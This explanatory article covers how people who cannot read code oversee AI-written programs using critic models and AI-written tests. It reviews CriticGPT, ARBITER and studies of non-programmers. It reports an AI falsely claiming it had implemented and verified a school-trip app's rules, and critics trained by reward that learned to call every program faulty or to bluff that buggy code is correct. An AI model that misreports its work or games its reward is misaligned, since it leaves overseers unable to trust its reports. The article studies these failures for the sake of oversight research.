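# AI critics and AI-written tests as aids for people who oversee code they cannot read

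## What must a person who cannot read code rely on to check a program?

A computer program consists of code, which is a set of instructions written in a formal language. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code from a description in ordinary words, and people with no training in programming now use them to make software for their own work. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named the practice "vibe coding" in February 2025. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) quotes the post in which he said he accepted every change the model proposed and no longer read them.

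Unlike Karpathy, an expert who chose not to look at the code, a non-programmer is someone who cannot judge a program by reading its code, though they may know very well what the program should do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists Bolt and Replit among the platforms on which non-programmers build applications by conversation. Another platform, Lovable, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

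The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept the model's code, reject it or send it back. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and describe a loop in which a person states an intent, the model generates code, and the person evaluates the result and refines the request. People often accept the code based on how it behaves, without reading all of it. A person who cannot read code has little else to rely on unless someone or something reads it for them. They can now get help from AI models that criticise code in plain language and from tests that an AI model writes and runs.

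### A refund rule with one wrong symbol

Take the owner of a guest house who asks an AI model for a tool to handle cancellations. Guests who cancel at least 7 days before arrival should get a full refund, and guests who cancel later should get half. The model produces a working tool with a form, a list of bookings and, somewhere underneath, these two lines:

```
if days_left > 7: refund = paid
else: refund = paid / 2
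```

The sign `>` means "more than", but the owner asked for "at least", which a programmer would write as `>=`. So a guest who paid 200 and cancels exactly 7 days ahead gets 100 back instead of 200. The refund is correct on every other day.

The owner's sentence about refunds is the specification, which can be anything that states what a program should do, from one line in a prompt to a long list of exact examples. The `>` is a defect, or bug, which is a place where the program does something other than what was wanted.

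A second doubt, unrelated to the wrong symbol, arises because the owner never settled how to count days. Suppose a guest is due on a Saturday at 15:00 and cancels on the Saturday before, at 20:00. That is 7 days' notice by calendar date, which earns 200, but 6 days and 19 hours by the clock, which earns 100. Both ways of counting are reasonable. The model has to pick one to write the code, and the owner may never learn that there was a choice. Until she decides, it makes no sense to call either version defective.

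Real requests often leave gaps like this, and usually one choice is more clearly right than it is here. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* describes an experiment by the security company Tenzai, which had five AI coding agents build the same three applications from identical prompts. The prompts didn't rule out orders for negative quantities in a shop, and four of the five agents built shops that accepted them. No shopkeeper wants such orders, but few would think to forbid them in writing. SecurityWeek does concede that the prompt can be blamed for the result.

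### What reading shows and running does not

Running a program shows what it does with one input, while the code contains the rule for every input. A programmer who reads `days_left > 7` next to the owner's sentence can see the mistake without running the program. If the owner tries one cancellation 10 days ahead and another 3 days ahead, she sees two correct refunds. Only a cancellation exactly 7 days ahead exposes the defect, and she has no particular reason to try it.

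The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. He knew this was an exaggeration. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he also discussed a program with a finite set of inputs, which can be proved correct by trying them all. The refund rule on its own is almost simple enough to test this way. If the tool counts whole days up to a year ahead, there are 366 values to try. With the time of day, changed bookings and guests who cancel after they were due to arrive, there are soon too many cases for anyone to try.

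A rule can also hold on one route through a program and fail on another. Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, report on a real commission much like the owner's. One of them, a primary-school teacher with no programming background, had Google's AI Studio build an application for managing school trips. Her specification allowed only pupils born after 2013 and at least six years old at enrolment, and the summary delivered with the application listed both rules as built in. When she picked a birth date from the on-screen calendar, the application refused years that were too early. When she typed the date by hand, it stored anything, including dates in the future. She found the fault by running the program, but testing the application took the pair more than 24 working hours, though the AI had built it in about seven minutes. She also had the help of her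 co-author, a computer scientist, who inspected the database.

Security is harder to judge from the screen because it depends on how the program behaves when someone misuses it. Deng and colleagues had AI agents read the code of 200 publicly deployed applications, and two of the researchers then confirmed each finding. They found at least one vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can exploit, in 91% of the applications. All were open-source web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, so the figure may not carry over to others. In one application, the login code looked up the user's email address and let the person in without checking a password, with only a note to add the check later. An owner who logged in with her own password would see nothing wrong, though she could catch the defect if she thought to try a wrong password. In another, the coding agent added an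 access-key check to a new set of functions but left 11 older entry points unguarded. Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal that defect, since an ordinary user never sends a request without a key.

The missing password check is also an example of an omitted step. According to SecurityWeek, omissions were Tenzai's main worry too: in almost all cases the agents had not attempted security controls, and they had rarely built them badly. The refund tool might lack a line that marks a refund as paid, so that a second click pays the guest twice. A programmer who looks for that line will notice that it is missing, but the owner sees only a refund button that works.

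Reading code is still an imperfect check. The median application in the wider collection from which Deng and colleagues drew their sample had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and few programmers would read all of that for a small tool, though they can at least open the file that handles the money. Programmers and non-programmers seem to differ more in what they can do about a risk than in whether they know of it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 people, found that non-developers and professionals were about equally aware of AI code's limitations, but that professionals checked more consistently.

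### What the owner has in front of her

In place of the code, then, the owner has up to three kinds of evidence.

A person who cannot read code can still run the program. She can enter a booking of 200, cancel it and check without help whether the refund is right, but she has to trust that the program works in the cases she did not try.

She may also have a written critique from a critic model, which is a language model that someone has trained or prompted to point out problems in another output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built one at OpenAI that takes a question and an answer and attaches comments to quoted parts of the answer. On the refund tool, a good comment would read something like: "The condition is true only when more than 7 days remain, so a guest who cancels exactly 7 days ahead receives half. The request was for at least 7 days."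 The owner can check this comment by trying the case it names. The paper's own illustration is a comment on a program meant to open files from one folder only. The critic objected that the program compared only the beginning of the file's address, which a folder with a similar name would also satisfy, and recommended a different built-in function. The objection is sound, but a non-programmer has to trust that it is, and that the critic has not overlooked something worse.

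In AI code review, a critic model works inside a software project and comments on each proposed change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, once it could open the whole project and run code. With only the changed lines, it had often lacked context. For instance, the two lines above from the guest house example contain the number 7 and a quantity called `days_left`, but whether it counts dates or hours depends on code elsewhere.

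Last, she may have a list of passed tests. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. The source of the expected answer is called the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "no" for 1900, the test can confirm that answer only if the oracle supplies the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the correct answers ready, which testers call the oracle problem.

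Suppose a test for the refund tool uses a guest who paid 200 and cancels 7 days ahead. If the expected answer comes from the owner's sentence, it is 200. The program returns 100, so the test fails and exposes the defect. But a model can also take the expected answer from what the code currently does. Then the expected answer is 100, and the test passes. Mughal and Bilal call this kind of oracle implementation-derived, and note that it will catch later changes to the code but no bug that is already in it. The owner sees a line such as "refund at 7 days: passed", which is worse than no test because it reports as passed the very case she ought to worry about. To rely on such a list, she has to trust both the choice of inputs and the expected answers, and she may not see either. She also has to hope that the test does not repeat the code's misreading of "at least", which would be a shared error,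 a mistake present in both the code and the check on it.

Better tests do not remove the doubt about whether to count dates or hours. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one user's oracle, or standard for correct behavior, may differ from another's. A guest who cancelled at 20:00 will count dates, while an owner with an empty room may prefer to count hours.

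### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three numbers describe how good a check is, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 guest houses commission the same tool, and 10 of the resulting programs contain the `>` defect while the other 90 are correct. A critic model reviews them all. It flags 8 of the faulty programs and 18 of the correct ones. (These figures are invented.)

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
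|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real defects that the check catches | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct code that the check flags as faulty | 18 of 90, or 20% |
| Precision | Share of the check's warnings that are right | 8 of 26, or about 31% |

About two in three of the reviewer's warnings are wrong, which an owner who has heard that it catches 80% of bugs would probably not guess. Correct programs outnumber faulty ones by nine to one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false warnings than true ones. A clean review is more informative in this example. Of the 74 programs that drew no warning, 2 are faulty, so a clean review lowers the chance that a program is faulty from 10% to a little under 3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

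A reviewer that comments more freely usually catches more defects but also raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for precision, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool. They treat the value of a comment as the chance that it is right times what it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. They had software engineers in mind. For the guest-house owner, the effort of checking varies enormously between comments. Checking the one about day 7 takes her a minute, but she would have to hire somebody to check the one about file addresses.

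### Why alignment researchers take an interest

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, expect the owner's position to become common. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Research on it looks for ways to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In the paper's proposed experiments, non-experts who understand a task but lack some crucial skill try to get reliable work out of a model, and experts only score the result at the end. The guest-house owner is like these non-experts, since she knows the refund policy better than anyone but cannot read the line of code that carries it out. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the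 problem may soon become a practical one, because models could come to write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's reviewer might count as one, however, since it checks every change the company's engineers propose and grew partly out of the critic that McAleese and colleagues presented as a scalable oversight method. Code is a convenient test case because running it can often settle a disagreement. If a critic model reports that a guest on day 7 gets only half and the model that wrote the tool denies it, the owner can enter the booking and see. A dispute over medical advice cannot be settled this way. Even with code, somebody has to know the right answer, and running the program will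 not tell the owner whether her policy's 7 days should be counted in dates or hours.

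## What do non-programmers catch without help?

A critic model or a set of tests helps the guest-house owner only if it catches defects that she would have missed on her own. It is hard to say how many she would miss, because much of the evidence is people's own accounts of how they check AI-written code, and the most direct study, with marketing and sales staff, was small.

### Knowing the risk and acting on it

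The survey *From Prompting to Verification* compared three groups of 54 people, all of whom had used AI to write code. The non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. The novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and the professionals wrote, maintained or reviewed code for their work or research. Everyone rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the median answers to some of them:

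| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If an error occurs, I re-prompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
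| Sometimes I give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows show differences between the groups that chance would not easily explain. When something goes wrong, non-developers are more likely than professionals to ask the model to try again, and more likely to give up. Even these differences are modest. Group membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers on re-prompting and 7% on giving up. The groups were similarly aware of the code's limitations, as the first row shows, and their answers to five other statements about its quality did not differ significantly either.

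Respondents also reported how often they check AI code before using it. About 45% of professionals answered "always". The most common answer among novices was "often". Non-developers tended to choose lower frequencies, and some of them answered "never", which nobody in the other groups did.

That seems to conflict with the third row of the table, where non-developers agree as readily as professionals that they test or review code carefully. But the statement covers both testing and reviewing, so a professional who reads every line and a shop owner who clicks through every screen could both truthfully agree.

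Non-developers may also check less because a faulty hobby project does little harm. Some 65% of them used AI code for hobbies and only 28% for work, while 69% of professionals used it for work. The researchers did not adjust for this difference. They did adjust for how long and how heavily people had used AI coding tools and how many hours a week they coded without them, after which a person's group no longer predicted any of the three behaviors. This does not show that programming skill is irrelevant, because hours spent coding without AI are close to what makes someone a programmer. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, and people who did more of it checked more often and re-prompted less.

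The paper calls the pattern a perception-action gap and offers it as a hypothesis, because the evidence is self-reported. The questions about awareness were also very general, so someone could agree that AI code is fragile without ever considering that a login page might not check the password.

### Running the program as a substitute for checking

Running the code once to see if it works is equally common in all three groups. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review by the same researchers, suggests how much people rely on this check. They collected 132 accounts of quality checking from blogs, forums and other practitioner sources. In 36% of the accounts, people skipped checking and often took code that ran without errors to be good enough. In 29% they tested or edited the code by hand, in 18% they trusted it without checking, and in 10% they left the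 checking to the AI. These figures probably overstate how careless people are, because the review looked for vibe coding and excluded experienced developers who kept full oversight.

People who can read code rely on running it too. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts by scientists who program. Most were at American universities, and their median experience was six years. Each described one recent task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable. Many mentioned more than one check.

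| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Compared with a second AI tool | 0.4% |

The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted only what people wrote down and took "I tested it" to mean running the code unless the scientist mentioned a test suite. The accounts also date from the summer of 2025, when most of these scientists weren't yet using agents that run and test the code they write. Still, reading the code was much rarer than running it, and the researchers did not detect that experienced programmers read it more often than beginners.

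The scientists' confidence in their own judgment also showed no reliable link with the checks they reported. It rose with their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. An owner's certainty that she has checked her refund tool properly may therefore mainly reflect her trust in the AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 36 people on programming tasks. Participants readily noticed visible failures but often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident.

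The scientists have a large advantage over the owner because they can open the code when a result looks wrong. But some of their better checks need no programming. One scientist made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out and ran the code on them. The owner can do the same with an invented booking of 200, provided she thinks of cancelling it exactly 7 days ahead.

### What shows on the screen

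Whether non-programmers can catch an error by running a program depends on whether the error is visible in the output. A scientist who asks for a bar chart with different colors can check the result by looking at the chart. But if the AI loses some records while merging two sets, the result may look as tidy as a correct one.

Applications with buttons and forms can look fine and still contain many errors. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had two AI models and the Lovable platform each build four web applications, then add and change features on request. The researchers wrote down beforehand how each application should behave and checked every version by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, many of them in applications that still seemed to work. All three systems built a photo gallery that stored the user's favorites by their position on the page, so different photos were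 marked as favorites after a reload. All three also built a conference scheduler that limited each speaker to one slot, then removed that limit when asked to allow several speakers per slot.

Users can see either failure without reading code, but they have to reload the page or retest an old rule after asking for something unrelated. The researchers had a written list of expectations to remind them what to check, and they did not measure how many ordinary users would notice the failures.

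The primary-school teacher with the application for school trips is one example of what a persistent user can find. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) lists the complaints that she and her co-author sent back to the AI. More than 20 are under "bugs", and many of those concern the order in which things appear. The more serious ones include a pupil's age that stayed the same after a correction to the birth date, and headings in a financial table that had slipped one column to the left. The two co-authors also asked for a rule that the original specification had left out, that a class starting in the autumn of one year can go on trips only in that year or the next. Someone who works in a school would see at once that this rule was missing.

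The AI replied that it had implemented and verified everything. When the pair tried the birth dates again, the application still accepted any date typed by hand, including one in the year 1. They caught the false assurance by repeating the action that had failed before, which any owner could do. But this is a single case, and the teacher had a computer scientist beside her, so it does not show how much of the list she would have produced alone. Recall also cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many faults they missed.

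### Reading an explanation in place of the code

The owner could also look for mistakes in the model's plain-language explanation of its code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well business people do this. The 10 participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, had at least an undergraduate degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience in programming or data science.

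Each participant judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. The analyses answered questions a manager might ask, such as why sales peaked on certain dates or how discounts affect sales. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote and ran the code, then described its methods and results. Participants saw only this description, which the researchers had corrected where necessary so that it matched the code and people without a technical background could understand it.

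They also took several steps to make participants suspicious of the AI. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

Every analysis contained at least one flaw, and participants found none of the flaws consistently. Many were noticed by only one participant, and all ten participants missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to find the settings that would maximize sales, but it searched only within the ranges the company had used in the past. This ruled out spending more on advertising than ever before, which is an obvious idea for a marketer, but nobody objected. Most participants also missed that an explanation of sudden sales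 peaks ignored holidays.

These are not failures of technical knowledge, since 72% of the flaws participants reported involved technical content. That may just reflect what there was to find, as six of the paper's eight sample flaws are also technical. People seem to have had more trouble noticing what the AI had left out than what it had done wrong. Nobody, for instance, named a factor the AI should have added to its sales model, such as the delayed effect of advertising. Omissions were also Tenzai's concern about AI agents' code, so this weakness matters for software too.

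Some participants wanted something more concrete to look at. One analysis measured the accuracy of its sales forecasts by their average squared error, about 134 million, a number that means little to most people. A chief marketing officer complained of having no data or illustration: "we're just supposed to trust the results."

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's choices in paragraphs of text, and accepted them because they didn't think of alternatives. In a second survey, they gave 18 new participants explanations broken into separate steps. For half the tasks, each participant also saw two plausible alternatives to each step.

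The clearest effect was in a pricing task, where the AI was supposed to test prices from $800 to $1,200 but tried only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed. In the second, 8 of 9 noticed when the steps were laid out, but only 4 of 9 did when alternatives were shown as well. This is weak evidence that clear steps help and that adding alternatives undoes the benefit. With nine people per format, a gap between 8 and 4 would occur by chance about one time in eight, and the layout made no substantial difference for any other flaw. The second survey also used new AI responses, so the layout may not explain the difference from the first survey.

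The alternatives had mixed effects on other tasks. On four of the eight, people who saw them found the most flaws by a wide margin, but not the flaws the alternatives addressed. Perhaps a list of options made them think harder in general. On three others, including the pricing task, people did better without them. The alternatives there were often technical, such as a different type of statistical model, while the real flaws were simpler. Only some participants recognized a better option when they saw one, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference.

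It is unclear how far this applies to the guest house. Virk and Liu left out errors that are visible only in the code, and they corrected the explanations, which gave people a better chance of catching errors than they would normally have. A faithful explanation of the refund tool would say that guests get a full refund if they cancel "more than 7 days" ahead, and the owner might well notice that this differs from "at least 7 days". An uncorrected explanation could just repeat her own wording. But she knows her refund policy far better than the participants knew an imaginary television company, and she can try the tool, while they could only read a text.

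The study also can't show how often these participants would have rejected sound work, because every analysis in it had a flaw. Some of their objections were certainly mistaken. For example, a real estate manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the sales model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice.

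## How is a critic model trained to find bugs, and what did it add to human review?

A critic model could raise the objections that did not occur to the business people in Virk and Liu's study. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea at OpenAI on summaries of stories and articles. They trained a language model on critiques that people had written, then asked paid reviewers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Reviewers who saw eight critiques by the model listed about 50% more. A longer list does not prove a better review, since people may accept false objections. The researchers therefore had some writers hide a flaw in their summaries. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The share of their objections that the writer considered valid hardly changed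 (71% with help, 73% without). But these reviewers could check any objection against a text they could read, which a non-programmer can't do with code.

### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, and the version of ChatGPT they compared it with both started from the same GPT-4 model. Most of the programs came from requests and answers that OpenAI was already using to train ChatGPT.

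First, a contractor added a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT had written. The wrong symbol in the refund tool would be a simple example. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code, and checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this last requirement, but the requirement still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

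The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained a trivial complaint or a problem that wasn't there, and how good it was overall.

OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict how highly a contractor would rank a critique. The critic then wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and training made the critic more likely to write the kinds that scored well. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in much the same way, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

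Planted bugs make critiques easier to judge, even though ChatGPT made plenty of bugs of its own. A person who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't easily tell a complete critique from one that misses the worst problem. They may also struggle to verify an obscure claim, or may simply prefer the better-written critique. When two contractors compared the same critiques of poorly rated but unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more often when the program had a planted bug and they had a description of it, and they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug. Like the oracle in a test, the description supplies a right answer from outside the critique.

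Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in OpenAI's automated evaluations. McAleese and colleagues suspect the contractors' disagreements produced a poor reward model.

### Finding more and inventing more

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and invented problems, and training did not remove this trade-off. By default, the trained critic invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but sometimes missed more real ones.

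The researchers therefore added a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. The search forces the critic to start a comment by highlighting a passage of the code, so it can't stop early. The critic writes four versions, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of those with another forced comment, again in four versions, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The search picks the one with the highest total:

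total = reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Suppose one critique of the refund tool highlights two passages and has a reward score of 2.0, while another highlights five and scores 1.4 (invented figures). With a length modifier of 0, the search picks the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3 per highlight, the short critique totals 2.6 and the long one 2.9, so the search picks the long one. An extra comment raises the total only if it lowers the reward score by less than the modifier, which keeps the search from padding a critique with comments that the reward model rates badly.

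McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave critiques with two to five highlighted passages on average. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

### How CriticGPT compared with paid reviewers

For comparison, contractors reviewed the same kind of Python programs themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

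The researchers used two sets of faulty programs. One contained planted bugs. The other contained natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier reviewer had noticed. On the natural errors, the contractors' preferences were as follows, with ties counted as half:

| Comparison on natural errors | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
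| CriticGPT or ChatGPT without special training | 62.7% |

A rate of 50% would mean no preference, so these are clear but moderate advantages. The comparisons in the first and last rows both gave 63%. The paper's abstract cites the comparison with people, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), cites the one with ChatGPT. The announcement's claim that people with CriticGPT outperform those without help 60% of the time refers to the middle row. That figure measures how often another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help, not how many bugs anyone found.

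The gap was wider on planted bugs. Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the paid reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why. The main reason was that people made fewer comments. In some cases they also didn't know particular code libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

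The test on natural errors probably favored the human reviewers, because a person had already caught every one of those errors. Every program in both sets had a known bug, so neither comparison can measure how often CriticGPT would report a bug in a correct program.

In a third experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT, without the search, on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor re-rated the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

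The two groups of answers differ, so the result doesn't show that critiques quadruple the number of problems people find. The 24% seems to refer only to answers that the critic had flagged, which should contain more problems than flawless-rated answers in general. A contractor may also have believed a critique that was wrong. Still, the result shows that first reviewers miss real problems and that a critic can help people decide where to look again. It also means that roughly three out of four flagged answers had no confirmed problem of that severity.

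### What the human reviewers contributed

Contractors working with CriticGPT received a form already filled in with its critique. They often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own. The resulting critiques were about as complete as those CriticGPT wrote alone, and much more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than people produced alone.

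So the contractors contributed mainly by throwing out bad comments, which requires recognizing them. McAleese and colleagues print a critique of a message-encryption program that shows how hard this would be for a non-programmer. CriticGPT objected that the program loads its encryption library under a name shared with an outdated, insecure library, and that it ignores a tag that can reveal whether somebody has tampered with a message. The researchers note that at least one of the critique's comments is made up, but don't indicate which. Both objections warn of a security risk in the same confident tone, so someone who can't read the code can't tell from the wording whether either is real.

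The result for teams therefore does not carry over to the guest-house owner, since nobody in the experiment was in her position. If she can't filter the critic's comments, she gets roughly what the critic produces alone, including problems it has invented. Experience doesn't fully protect reviewers either. According to OpenAI's announcement, trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing invented problems.

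McAleese and colleagues report another experiment in an appendix that is closer to the decision an overseer has to make. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find one that worked, while an early version of the critic got a single attempt at each critique. A stronger critic might well have helped, but the experiment shows that critiques can be rated better than other critiques without making people better at choosing between programs.

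There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. The programs were very short, with altered answers averaging about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), far less than a typical vibe-coded application. CriticGPT could not look through several files, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many parts of a program. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural ones, so the critic learned to leave out some types of error that contractors had rarely planted. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate quite high. OpenAI later wrote that this work was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

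### Rewarding critiques that lead to working code

CriticGPT's training depended on people's judgments of critiques, but several newer methods use the results of running code instead. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic earns a reward if the revised program passes a set of tests, so nobody has to judge the critique. The critic sees test results early in its training but has to work without them afterwards.

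These results are for CodeContests, a collection of hard contest problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, wrote the code and was also the starting point for the critic. All figures are percentages of all the problems in the collection.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained, one round | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Trained, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
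| Untrained, five rounds | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 |
| Trained, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The last column shows the damage false alarms do when nobody filters them out. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, and a single round of comments from the untrained critic broke nearly one in four of those. Training cut that to about one in nine. This matters for people who can't judge a critique and pass it straight back to the coding model, as non-developers who re-prompt when something goes wrong might.

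The critic also helped a stronger model that it had not trained with. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the problems alone, 23.03% after one round of comments and 25.45% after five. On an easier set of basic programming exercises, the original model's score rose only from 77.83% to 78.84% after one round. All these models are now old, and the exact scores matter less than the comparison between trained and untrained critics.

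Other critics since then have also been built for coding models. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics on critiques by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that they raised the share of real software problems that six coding agents resolved by between 5.6% and 16.0%. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a coding model and a critic together. The critic predicts which of several programs will pass the tests, and its scores count in the coding model's training only to the extent that they match the actual results. This approach solved an average of 48.3% of the problems in six programming sets, compared with 44.9% for training on test results alone and 41.2% for a system that only told an untrained model to act as a reviewer.

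None of these rewards depends on whether a person could understand the critique, so a comment that is useless to the guest-house owner still receives the full reward if the coding model can act on it.

The reward is also only as reliable as the tests. An audit cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public training collections accept at least one wrong solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that about a quarter of the code changes that pass the tests are wrong. For example, a change may fix the reported problem but break something nearby that no test covers. These findings are about training coding models, but a critic that learns from the same tests would also be rewarded for advice that leads to wrong code.

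### Rewarding critics for proof of a bug

A critic can also learn to back up its objection with an input on which the program fails, such as a cancellation exactly 7 days ahead for the refund tool. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called ARBITER to do this for programming-contest problems. ARBITER reads the problem and a program, runs its own experiments, and gives a verdict and an explanation. If the verdict is that the program is faulty, it must also supply such an input.

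At first the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the critic could score well by calling nearly everything faulty, and it almost stopped running experiments. In the final scheme, a correct "faulty" verdict earns only 0.05 points out of 1. An input that breaks the program earns 0.75, and smaller steps, such as producing an input that the problem allows, earn the rest. The critic gets no points for a correct explanation.

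With this training, the share of faulty programs for which the critic found a working input rose from 40.61% to 62.67%. Larger general-purpose models can do better without it. Claude Opus 4.8 found a working input for about 76% of programs, with one attempt at each and no ability to run code.

A working input is good but not conclusive evidence that the explanation is also right. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's explanations. Excluding programs that could not run, the critic had supplied a working input for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. The researchers could confirm that an input worked because they had a reference solution for every problem. The guest-house owner has no reference solution, but she knows the right answer for a refund on day 7.

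ARBITER's training also shows how a reward can shift the balance between missed bugs and false alarms. In one comparison, the researchers added a penalty for passing a faulty program. On difficult problems, when the critic judged a program correct, it was right 80.98% of the time, up from 77.78% without the penalty. But it also raised false alarms on 37.14% of the correct programs, up from 23.33%. The researchers left the penalty out of the final version.

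Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such a reward will teach a critic to bluff. Their critic can call a program correct, which earns a reward *b* without any check, because tests can't prove that a program is correct. Or it can call the program buggy and supply an input, which earns a reward *r* if the input exposes a bug. Suppose the critic's inputs work with probability *p*. On a buggy program, the honest answer then earns *p* × *r* on average, while the bluff always earns *b*. Training favors whichever pays more, so as a first approximation honesty survives if

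*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

One of the two code models in the study found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training. The reward for a proven bug therefore had to be at least 1 / 0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for an unchecked "correct". When the ratio in the formula was 0.95, both models ended up labeling almost every buggy program correct.

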